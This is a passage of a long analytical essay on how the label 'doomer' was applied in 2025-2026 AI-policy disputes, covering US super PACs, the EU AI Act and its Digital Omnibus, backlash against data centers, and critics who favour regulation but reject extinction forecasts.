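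Even so, Bove defines a doomer by a belief about the future, not by support for a law. Carson could fall outside that definition if he thinks AI will be good for people on the whole but wants rules to reduce its harms. So could a legislator who likes AI and wants employers to tell applicants when software has scored them. Bove broadened the prediction that makes someone a doomer, while Areas Munhoz and Brody used the word without requiring any prediction.

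Sacks also worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states". Neither he nor Bove gave a source for the number. It is much more plausible as a rough count of proposed bills, most of which would never become law, than as a count of laws already in force. That many laws would average 24 per state, which is hard to believe when Utah and Florida each spent months on one bill and then dropped it. Sacks did say "if we have" that many laws, so he may have been imagining that all the bills would pass. But a reader could easily miss the "if" and conclude that companies already had 1,200 laws to obey.

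### What Leading the Future called its opponents

Leading the Future had the strongest motive of anyone in this fight to insult supporters of state AI laws. Its leaders were Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. When they launched it in August 2025, they said they faced a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI, keep American workers from benefiting from it and "erect a patchwork of regulation".

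SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported that one of the group's "stated goals" was to counter "doomer" voices in the technology world who wanted to regulate AI before it became too powerful. The quotation marks suggest that someone at the super PAC used the word, but the article doesn't quote anyone using it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, covering the launch a day later, attributed the phrase "AI doomers" to Sacks. Moffatt and Vlasto's statement, which both articles print, does not contain the word. On this evidence, it more likely came from the press or Sacks than from the super PAC.

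Vlasto later described his opponents in similar terms. In November 2025 he told Weigel, in Weigel's paraphrase, that Bores was doing the bidding of the effective altruism movement. The added comment that the movement "has nightmares about AI" may be Weigel's own. Such an accusation usually accompanies the use of "doomer" by association, though the word does not appear here. Bores replied that the super PAC seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". A month later Vlasto told Areas Munhoz and Brody that he was fighting a "sophisticated, well-funded network" with an "ideological agenda" to slow American AI. Most of this amounts to calling opponents decels, since it describes what they want to do rather than what they expect to happen.

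The Philadelphia Inquirer's report about super PACs and the AI safety community is still the best evidence that the industry's side used the word "doomer". Nothing in the report suggests that these super PACs also used it for musicians, nurses or fair-housing lawyers.

In June 2026 an activist group called the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz traced a network of offensive anonymous accounts to people connected to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page against the super PAC, gives one account's name as "Jonathan Doomer" and alleges that it was meant to frame activists by calling for political violence. Both sources are openly hostile to the super PAC, and a connection to people around it does not prove that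 its leaders approved the account. If the allegation is true, someone on the industry's side used "doomer" for a caricature of a violent extremist. Even then, the insult would be aimed at people alarmed enough about AI to seem capable of violence.

The super PAC also had a good reason to avoid the word in public, since calling worried voters doomers was unlikely to win them over. A November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman found that only 17 percent of Americans wanted to see more AI in everyday life. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm responded with advertisements that promised national standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property.

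### Shorthand or insult

Reporters who cover a contest between two camps need a short name for each. Party names didn't work here because Stewart and Carson came from different parties, and Leading the Future had one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. "Pro-AI" suited the industry's side, and Areas Munhoz and Brody used it several times, but it would have made Carson's side "anti-AI", a label he rejected. "Boomers" and "doomers" were short and rhymed, and Washington readers would recognize at least one of them.

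Convenience explains the Punchbowl reporters' use of "doomers" much better than deliberate insult does. They gave the other side a matching nickname, "boomer," which isn't flattering either. They also described both sides fairly and gave Carson plenty of room to explain himself. Reporters who wanted to discredit him would be unlikely to print his best answer to the charge, as they did.

The camps were also real, at least financially. Leading the Future and Public First, the network that grew out of Carson and Stewart's effort, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October Leading the Future was struggling to raise money and its rivals had become a major force.

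The people in each camp were harder to classify. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, notes that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen a state law it once opposed, while the company's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wanted to override state laws. "Boomer" therefore poorly describes OpenAI's position, and not everyone who opposed preemption held "doomer" views.

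This kind of convenience doesn't explain Fortune's article, which has no second camp with a nickname. Deliberate insult isn't a good explanation either, because Bove kept some distance from the term with "so-called" and quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was uncomfortable that AI companies were left to govern themselves. Perhaps Bove took a word that Sacks was known for and used it to summarize what Sacks had said. If so, the insult lost some of its hostility and gained a wider meaning as it passed from an official to a reporter.

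The super PACs in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report probably used "doomer" as a deliberate insult, since they had a stake in the fight and the word made their opponents sound unreasonable. Across these examples, though, people with a motive to insult mostly aimed the word at the AI safety community, while reporters with no obvious motive applied it more widely. That is some evidence against the view that politicians and companies turned the word into a catch-all.

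Other terms were available. Hashim and Irwin covered the same contest and wrote about "AI safety PACs" and "accelerationist" ones. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who supports preemption, called the broad group the "anti-AI coalition" and used "doomsayers" only for people who say AI will cause human extinction.

Ng had a reason to merge the two groups. He suspected some campaigners of choosing whichever worry polled best. A British study of which messages alarm the public had found that warnings about extinction persuaded few people, while warnings about warfare and the environment worked better. Warnings about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. Ng wrote that people who sincerely fear extinction deserve respect for their honesty, and he criticized more harshly those who keep changing their argument. Others who share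 his suspicion might call a child-safety advocate a doomer in disguise.

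## The EU AI Act

Andrew Ng was not the first to suspect that people who fear extinction were behind rules on other subjects. In *2024*, Techdirt's review of that year, Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the European Union's AI Act a "cautionary tale" about AI panic. The description is surprising because the Act mostly deals with things like hiring software and credit scores. But legislators later added rules for the most powerful AI models, and some of the people who wanted those rules do fear extinction.

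### Rules on uses and rules on models

The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, proposed the Act in April 2021. *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (Ruschemeier, 2026) explains that it follows the model of product safety law, in which companies can show that a product complies by meeting technical standards. The rules are stricter for more dangerous uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It sets conditions on "high-risk" uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Colorado's law covered similar uses. Most other AI is subject to few requirements or none.

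During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. These rules apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for. The Act sets extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

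| | Rules on uses | Rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Commission proposal, 2021 | Changes by national governments and the European Parliament, 2022 and 2023 |
| **Example** | Software that ranks job applicants | The model behind a chatbot |
| **Main duties** | Data quality, transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses | Documentation for all models; risk assessments and incident reports for those with systemic risk |
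| **Start date** | Bans from February 2025; high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

Supporters of the rules on systemic risk might well expect extinction, while supporters of the rules on uses have no particular reason to. Recital 110, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, mentions problems with controlling AI, as well as chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

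But people had other reasons to want rules on models. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) defended such rules by pointing to biased algorithms that had falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. It called these harms "neither hypothetical nor confined to the future". The example better supports rules on uses, since a government can wrongly accuse people of fraud with a program much simpler than a chatbot. Still, it shows that the article based its argument on injustice rather than extinction.

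### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The 2021 proposal had a gap for programs built on another company's model. Suppose a company of 20 people in Lisbon built a program to sort CVs, using a language model from a large American company. The Lisbon company would have had to show that its program met the high-risk rules, even though it couldn't inspect the model. The American company, which could, would have had no duties because it hadn't built the model for hiring.

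The Council, which represents national governments, took up the problem in November 2021 under Slovenia's rotating presidency. Slovenia wanted to keep the gap. Under its draft, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), offering a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any duties. France held the presidency next and reversed this in May 2022 with a draft that covered general-purpose systems that people might put to high-risk uses. France's stated reason was "a fair sharing of responsibilities", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

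The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, was lobbying for a similar change that month. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed that developers of general-purpose systems assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and have an outside body check them before sale. It argued that small European companies could not carry the whole burden of complying with the Act. It also cited anti-Muslim bias in the language model GPT-3, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot that had told someone to commit suicide, but did not mention extinction.

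The Council of the European Union agreed on its version of the Act on December 6, 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, according to the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note for the final negotiations.

The idea of extra duties for the most powerful models took shape that autumn. A Council of the European Union draft of November 28 defined systemic risk as the potential for "serious negative impact" on the economy and society, including risks to national security and public health. A model would fall into this category if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if at least 10,000 European businesses had registered to use it. Someone worried only about AI escaping human control would have little reason to consider how many businesses used a model. The final Act lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, which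 brought in more models.

### Was the Act a product of panic?

Writing about the panic of 2023, Weiss-Blatt quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute predicting that there would soon be no humans left on the planet. "Next thing you know", she writes, he was addressing the US Congress and "successfully pushing the EU" to include general-purpose AI in the Act.

By May 2022, before ChatGPT and the public letters about extinction, the institute had made its case to the EU and France had written general-purpose systems into its draft, so the supposed order of events is wrong.

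She may still be right that the institute had some influence. Its paper and the French draft both put the new rules in Articles 4a to 4c. But according to the paper, France was already considering moving the text to Article 4a, so the institute may have been following France's plans. Others also wanted the change. The institute borrowed its argument about small companies from ALLAI, a responsible-AI organization, and credited a German member of the European Parliament with an earlier version of one proposal. It also didn't get everything it asked for, since the final Act does not require an outside body to approve every general-purpose model before release.

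The institute may have cared most about catastrophe and chosen arguments that European officials would find easier to accept. If so, a critic could call the rules on models a doomer project by association, as The Dossier did with Utah's bill. That label still would not apply to the rules on hiring software, which the Commission had proposed a year earlier.

Weiss-Blatt's account fits the systemic-risk rules better. Officials wrote them after prominent scientists had warned of extinction, and the warnings may well have made extra duties seem more urgent. But ChatGPT had also made powerful models a much bigger political issue, and the two influences are hard to separate. She notes that the Future of Life Institute proposed strict regulation above 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the Act. But she lists this among the movement's 2024 proposals, after the EU had made its deal, so the institute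 may have copied the number from the EU.

Weiss-Blatt's evidence that Europeans came to regret the Act is about the burden of regulation on companies. Gabriele Mazzini, whom she describes as the Act's architect, said that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high" and that companies might not find enough legal certainty in it. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote in a 2024 report on European competitiveness that regulatory barriers were "particularly onerous" for young technology companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had to comply with regulation before it could offer its video generator in Europe, though Weiss-Blatt acknowledges in a footnote that he was probably referring to several EU laws.

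These are reasons to think the Act is too broad or too burdensome, but not evidence that doomers made it so. California's SB 1047, which she also cites as a warning, fits her argument much better because it was aimed at catastrophic risk and had support from AI-safety groups.

### Engines, bureaucracy and doomsday

In November 2023, shortly before negotiators hoped to finish, Germany, France and Italy came out against binding rules on AI models. Fortune (2023) reported that they wanted companies like OpenAI to regulate themselves, with stricter rules for high-risk applications. The three governments were willing to accept rules on uses but opposed the part of the Act that people who fear human extinction from AI had most reason to want, so this was an obvious time for critics to complain about doomers.

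The French AI company Mistral, which lobbied against the rules on models, made a different argument. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023) that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He pointed out that people can write malware in the programming language C, and that governments ban the malware, not the language. A month earlier he had called Mistral's models "middleware" and said that the developers who build applications should make them safe, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). The comparison with C is weak because a general-purpose model may write malware on request, whereas a programmer using C has to write it. But Mensch's argument is about where to regulate, and it doesn't depend on what the other side expects AI to do.

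Social Europe reported that Mistral's head of EU relations, the former French minister Cédric O, pressed the French government to oppose the rules in the name of innovation. Mensch later softened his view. According to Bertuzzi (2025), he thought in March 2025 that the Act was premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state", and he considered Europe's fragmented market a bigger problem.

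Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closer to blaming doomers. The Star's *AI's future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023), an article about lobbying over AI rules, reports his worry that fearmongering by fellow scientists about "doomsday scenarios" was helping people who wanted to ban open-source research. He was criticizing scientists who predicted catastrophe, so "doomer" in its original sense would have fitted them. He treated those who wanted bans as a separate group that benefited from the fear.

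LeCun also complained that the rules on models were "Added late in the text". Marcus, in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, replied that they dated from May 2022, which is true of the rules on general-purpose AI as a whole. LeCun's complaint better fits the systemic-risk rules, which were only a few months old.

LeCun was still attacking people who fear AI in October 2026. Forlini (2026) interviewed him about rogue AI agents and his new company in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that he called effective altruism "super toxic" in the same interview. That headline's quotation refers to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of these remarks was about European law.

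American critics of the Act often complained about bureaucracy, and Sacks mocked European rule-writing in a similar spirit. In *Keep Open Source Free* (2023), Andrew Ng agreed with France and Germany that the proposed rules would burden companies that build models. Like Mensch, he wanted governments to regulate applications instead. *Innovation Can’t Win*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, has a subtitle about bureaucracy choking AI growth.

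Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, came closer to accusing legislators of needless fear. In an August 2026 Techdirt post, he objected to the Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content and wrote that the law was aimed at "a threat that never really materialized", by which he meant deepfakes, not extinction. Like Edward Longe, who attacked "AI alarmists" in Colorado, Masnick thought an ordinary AI rule addressed an exaggerated danger.

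A person could oppose the Act and still support regulation. In *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, Constantin (2026) reports that Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. As the title suggests, he also wanted someone other than the labs to check their work.

### The opposite complaint

Weiss-Blatt thought fear of extinction had given Europe too much regulation, but the Brussels think tank CEPS worried that it would lead to too little. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) criticized longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be the top priority. It argued that longtermists would rather discuss a hypothetical extinction than regulate the AI that hospitals and employers use now, and concluded that "they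 want the opposite of an AI Act."

Part of the argument was about discounting, which means giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit worth €1 million in a century counts as about €52,000 today. CEPS argued that longtermists use a rate of zero, and that the survival of humanity then outweighs every other goal, however uncertain the danger. This is a reasonable objection to planning around events centuries away, but it is weaker against people who expect extinction soon. At 3 percent, a harm 20 years away still counts for more than half its full value, so people can fear it without being longtermists.

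CEPS also noted that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had alluded to human extinction from AI in her 2023 State of the Union address, but that the reference "thankfully doesn't appear in the AI Act". CEPS thought alarmism had not swayed EU regulators, while Weiss-Blatt thought it had. The Act does not use von der Leyen's language, but its recital about controlling AI reflects some related concerns. The Future of Life Institute had also lobbied the EU for a stronger Act, which contradicts the claim that people worried about extinction wanted the opposite of an AI Act.

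CEPS used "doomer" in close to its original sense, for one side of a split in the AI community between "doomer" and "boomer" factions. It thought the firing and rehiring of Sam Altman at OpenAI in November 2023 had exposed this split. CEPS could hardly have called supporters of the Act doomers, since it saw the doomers as a threat to laws of that kind. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) also used the word for a side in a "fight over the risks of AI", not in a dispute over any particular EU law.

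### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to loosen the Act through a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. If European officials thought they had been wrong to let doomers persuade them to pass the law, the proposal was a good opportunity to say so.

The reasons they gave were mostly administrative. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) explains that the technical standards for high-risk AI were late and that many countries had not chosen authorities to enforce the rules. The company in Lisbon would have had to comply without knowing which tests its program should pass. The Commission also found that compliance might cost more than it had first estimated. It thought its changes could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, about half from dropping a requirement that companies make sure their staff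 understand AI.

This reflected a broader worry about competitiveness. According to Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026), Draghi said in September 2025 that "Europe's survival" was at stake and called for a pause in applying the Act. The article blamed the Omnibus on the Commission's fear of missing out on AI, citing von der Leyen's statement in February 2025 that AI would soon reach human-level reasoning. Many people who fear extinction from AI make similar forecasts, but by then she was using hers to argue that Europe should adopt AI faster. Ruschemeier similarly blamed the Omnibus on "AI hype" and the belief that regulation hinders innovation.

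The word "doomer" does not appear in any of the reasons that these sources report for loosening the Act. This is weak evidence, because EU documents are formal and someone may have used the word in a private meeting with a lobbyist. The choice of rules to loosen is stronger evidence that this was not a backlash against doomers. Such a backlash would have started with the systemic-risk threshold, but the Omnibus left that threshold alone and mainly delayed the rules on high-risk uses, which have the least to do with extinction. Armangau (2025) reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that the technology lobby group CCIA complained about the unchanged threshold, which it called "outdated" and wanted the EU to raise.

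Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that Parliament passed the Omnibus on June 16, 2026, the Council adopted it on June 29, and it took effect on July 27. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028. Legislators also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. The ban took effect this month.

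Neither side was entirely satisfied. BEUC, a European consumer group, had called the Commission's proposal deregulation for the benefit of Big Tech. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the Act overregulated high-risk AI and found the changes "more cosmetic than real". Only one of the standards for high-risk AI had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). If the rest are late again, companies could face the same uncertainty in December 2027.

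## Job losses and data centers

Many Americans who complain about AI are worried about losing a job or paying more for electricity because of a nearby data center, and they may have no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction. Both complaints have come up in arguments about "doomers", including two that involved David Sacks.

### What Sacks said doomers got wrong

On August 9, 2025, Sacks, who was then advising the White House on AI, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the whole post, which covers four predictions:

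| Prediction | Sacks's answer | Does it concern catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| **One model will rapidly improve itself into a "godlike superintelligence"** | The leading models perform about equally well and keep overtaking each other | Usually, because most people who warn of this fear that nobody could control the model |
| **A single dominant AI will turn everyone into paperclips** | Many AIs, with different people behind them, will balance each other | Yes |
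| **One company or other entity will hold all the power** | Five American companies are competing hard | Not in Sacks's version, which was about censorship |
| **AI will cause "apocalyptic" job losses** | People still have to prompt the models and check their work | No |

The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything on Earth, including people. Sacks was quoting the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, but the worry about concentrated power was Sacks's own. He thought the most likely bad outcome was that companies and the state would work together to control what people say.

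The sentence about jobs widens the meaning of "doomer" the most. In a post that mentions doomers at the beginning and end, Sacks called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself". He did not directly attribute those predictions to doomers, but a reader could easily conclude that anyone who expects mass unemployment is one.

Reporters read the post differently. In *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, Lichtenberg (2025) mentioned job losses just before calling uncontrollable superintelligence "the ultimate doomer prediction", a phrase that suggests there are lesser ones. Axios quoted most of the post but left out the sentence about jobs, and thought the main point was that no single model would dominate.

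Sacks's best evidence was the close competition between companies, though he admitted that the race "could change". Competition counts against the forecast of one runaway model, but it should not reassure workers, because five companies can replace them with AI as easily as one can. On jobs, he relied on the limits of the models at the time. Lichtenberg pointed to a survey that found layoffs rose 140 percent in July 2025, with nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". This is weak evidence too, because employers have reasons to blame technology for layoffs.

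### The *All-In* episode on data centers

A year later, two governors who had courted data centers were restricting them. Waldman (2026) reports in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash* that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused permits for new ones until regulators could determine their effects on the electric grid, the water supply and local communities. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had boasted in 2025 about Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion in the state. On August 18, 2026, he signed an order with strict new requirements on energy costs, transparency and the environment, and attacked "predatory developers" for trying to bully local officials, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain*. None of these reasons concerns extinction, although both governors also had to consider voters.

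Three days later Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, discussed the two governors in an episode with "Datacenter Panic" and "AI Doomer Trap" in its title. According to Shortform's automated summary, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), two of Sacks's co-hosts, the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis, said that the public opposition that had moved the governors came more from AI "doomerism" than from technical concerns about electricity or water. They also noted that the same politicians had approved cryptocurrency mining centers, which use a lot of power too.

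According to the summary, the two hosts, both prominent investors, blamed doomerism for local opposition to data centers. But the summary is unreliable. It places Dario Amodei at OpenAI, though he runs Anthropic, and elsewhere it attributes a different explanation to the same hosts, that voters oppose data centers because they see them as a way for the elite to extract wealth.

Other automated summaries also disagree. Summify (2026) blames the panic on doomerism and "mainstream political pushback", without attributing this view to a speaker. *PODCAST INTEL* says the hosts held almost the opposite view, that the real cause was inequality and distrust of tech founders.

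Palihapitiya's other remarks suggest what he might have meant. In December 2025 he said that the "Stop AI" movement was spreading because it sounded rational to Americans who were short of money, according to Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Warns Bernie Sanders' 'Stop AI' Message Sounds Rational* (2025). In June 2026 he accused the leaders of the big AI labs of destroying public trust through fearmongering and evasiveness, Asianet Newsable reported. The AI Daily Brief's *Why Everyone Suddenly Hates Data Centers* (2026) paraphrases a similar complaint about their "catastrophizing".

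Each time, he blamed AI executives for the public's mood and did not insult the public. So if he did say "doomerism" on August 21, he may well have meant the executives' predictions and thought these had frightened residents of Texas and Pennsylvania. Sacks had made a similar argument about the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### What opponents object to

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. The following month Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain themselves in their own words. The Washington Times (2026) and Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* give more of the breakdown:

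- **Resources:** 50 percent, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy
- **Quality of life**, such as traffic and property values: 22 percent
- **Cost of living**, such as higher utility bills: 20 percent
- **Pollution** of the air or water, or from noise: 16 percent
- **A negative view of AI in general:** 14 percent
- **Specific concerns about AI**, such as misuse or privacy: 13 percent
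- **Jobs**, including AI replacing workers: 12 percent

Opponents of data centers are sometimes wrong about the facts. The AI Daily Brief notes that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* overstated one figure for data center water use by a factor of 1,000, and that the figure kept circulating after the correction. It also argues that electricity prices haven't risen fastest in the places with the most data centers. These errors are worth correcting, but they don't show that the people who make them expect AI to destroy humanity.

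Many local governments have banned data centers. By August 2026 a tracker run by Interconnected Capital listed 97 county bans, 93 city bans and 28 town bans, according to The AI Daily Brief, and New York had become the first state to impose a full moratorium. Local bans tend to pass where opposition is already strong, so the count is a poor guide to national opinion, and it doesn't show why people supported the bans.

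### How much fear of AI adds

A more careful version of the hosts' supposed explanation is that people complain about water because it is a respectable complaint to raise at a zoning meeting, and that a general fear of AI makes them ready to believe the worst.

Polls give this some support. The AI Daily Brief cites an Echelon Insights poll in which people were roughly twice as likely to accept a coal plant nearby as an AI data center. A coal plant pollutes more, so pollution alone can't explain the difference. The newsletter also says that polls separating AI from data centers in general find that people object to the AI, but it gives no figures.

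*The American people really hate data centers*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that people dislike data centers because they dislike AI, large technology companies, big money and construction of any kind. Even power lines, which have very few drawbacks, polled about as badly as coal plants. This weakens the case that AI is the main cause, since people seem to object to almost any large project near their homes.

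Very little of this fear seems to be about extinction. In Gallup's survey, at most 27 percent of opponents had a negative view of AI or a specific concern about it, and people who fear extinction would most likely be in that group. The LessWrong post warns against relying on such breakdowns, because people often don't know why they oppose something. But it also calls existential risk a contributing factor that matters less than fear for jobs, and less than it should. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) likewise describes the local fights as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life.

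The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, the most direct attempt to separate people's reasons for supporting or opposing data centers, found that people combine them. It asked about AI development and four local or environmental factors. Close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents had considered all five. When opponents explained their views in their own words, the most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment".

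Bernie Sanders, who wants a national moratorium, is a partial exception. In *A history of the data center panic*, Masley left him out of a series on misguided fears about water and pollution because Sanders mostly talks about data centers in terms of AI risk. If that is right, opponents have a better reason to call Sanders a doomer than to call a homeowner one for worrying about a well.

Masley thinks AI risk is real and serious but doubts that blocking data centers will reduce it. The LessWrong post also treats extinction as a serious risk, but supports building more data centers in America, partly because the chips would otherwise go abroad. Fear of extinction therefore doesn't determine someone's view of data centers.

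### Pessimism or a position on regulation?

Most uses of "doomer" here describe pessimism about AI. In his 2025 post, Sacks criticizes people who make frightening forecasts, and he widens the word to cover a frightening forecast about jobs, but he doesn't mention any laws. In the *All-In* summaries, doomerism is a mood that leads voters to demand limits. Summify comes closest to merging pessimism with support for regulation when it describes the "AI doomer trap" as a combination of excessive fearmongering and a push for heavy regulation that could hand China the lead in AI.

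If "doomer" meant anyone who wants rules for data centers, it would cover most of the country, and politicians would have little to gain from using it as an insult. The AI Daily Brief reports a Morning Consult poll in which 57 percent preferred clear rules that let responsible projects go ahead, and another 23 percent wanted a moratorium on all new data centers.

At the end of August 2026, President Trump wrote that opponents of data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Novara Media's *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents*. He was insulting people for opposing AI projects, but the insult is much closer to "Luddite" than to "doomer".

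Industry figures mostly answered the practical complaints. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker published a defense of data centers based on water, taxes and jobs. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who had blamed "doomers" after the attack on Sam Altman's home, did not treat residents worried about electricity and water as part of that group. He told VandeHei and Allen that companies had to "show up, listen" and deal with the residents' concerns.

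Merchant (2026), in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, describes people in the industry calling the movement a Chinese-funded "psy-op". That charge is about who is behind the opposition and doesn't depend on any prediction about AI. In Wisconsin, the name-calling was instead aimed at a politician who had praised the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an advertisement against "Data Center David Crowley", a Democrat.

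### "Anti-tech extremist"

Police and intelligence agencies used a harsher label, anti-technology extremists. In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, which are regional offices where police forces share intelligence. International Business Times UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* quotes a passage in which WIRED said that agencies were watching this new and "worryingly broad" category of extremist.

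One document, from a New York City intelligence bureau, warned that the disruption AI causes over the next five years could fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity", according to WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*. The magazine could not find the term in any public FBI or Homeland Security guide to extremism.

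Calling someone a "doomer" accuses them of holding a mistaken or exaggerated belief about the future. Calling them an "anti-tech extremist" suggests that they might hurt someone or destroy something, whether or not they have made any predictions about AI. A doomer who has never broken a law could fairly object to being called an anti-tech extremist, while someone who firebombed a data center over its noise would deserve that label without being a doomer.

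The attack on Altman's home had shown that the threat of violence was real, and the New York document distinguishes protests from the violence that might follow them. The danger is that police will ignore this distinction. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* argues that the label already lumps together worries about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power.

Events in Philadelphia give that argument some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that the city's police had monitored social media posts criticizing data centers, and had warned in a late 2025 bulletin that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" the buildings. The police shared the bulletin with other law enforcement agencies. Residents can laugh off a podcaster who wrongly calls them doomers, but they may never find out if the police wrongly suspect them of extremism.

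## Advocates of AI rules who reject extinction forecasts

Some people who want the strictest rules for AI companies think predictions of human extinction are nonsense. If "doomer" had come to mean anyone who favors AI regulation, opponents of regulation would call these people doomers too, even though the word's original sense doesn't fit them. The advocates often use the word themselves, but for people who fear extinction.

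### The harms they want to regulate

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Timnit Gebru's research institute, wrote *The AI Con*, a book attacking exaggerated claims about AI, and host a podcast on the same theme. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna recalled a 2023 Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked participants for their p(doom). Hanna thought this was the wrong question because AI was already hurting people. Her examples were fake pornography of adults and children, automated weapons targeting in Gaza, and software that judges students' exams. *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, by Hanna and Bender, called for policy based on research into real harms.

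These critics mostly favor ordinary AI rules. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* describes "skeptics" who want stronger consumer protection from the Federal Trade Commission, antitrust action against AI companies, and audits of hiring software for bias, as New York City requires. Bender and Hanna's newsletter also supports a 32-hour work week and a "robot tax", according to Muldowney's *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (2025).

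Their argument reached a wider audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote that the warning had set off "mass panic" and that such panic creates the worst conditions for making good policy. They wanted the government to use existing laws instead. David Sacks had complained of something close to a "moral panic" three months earlier, so accusing people of panicking about AI doesn't show that someone opposes regulating it.

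A week later the same magazine ran a broader attack, *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper complained that people who fear extinction rely on imaginary scenarios, vague definitions and outcomes that nobody can assign a realistic probability. He also objected that whenever AI does something impressive, such as solving an old mathematics problem, they treat all their other predictions as more likely. This last objection is weaker than the others, because correctly predicting that AI would become very capable is some evidence of good judgment about capabilities, though it doesn't show that AI will escape human control.

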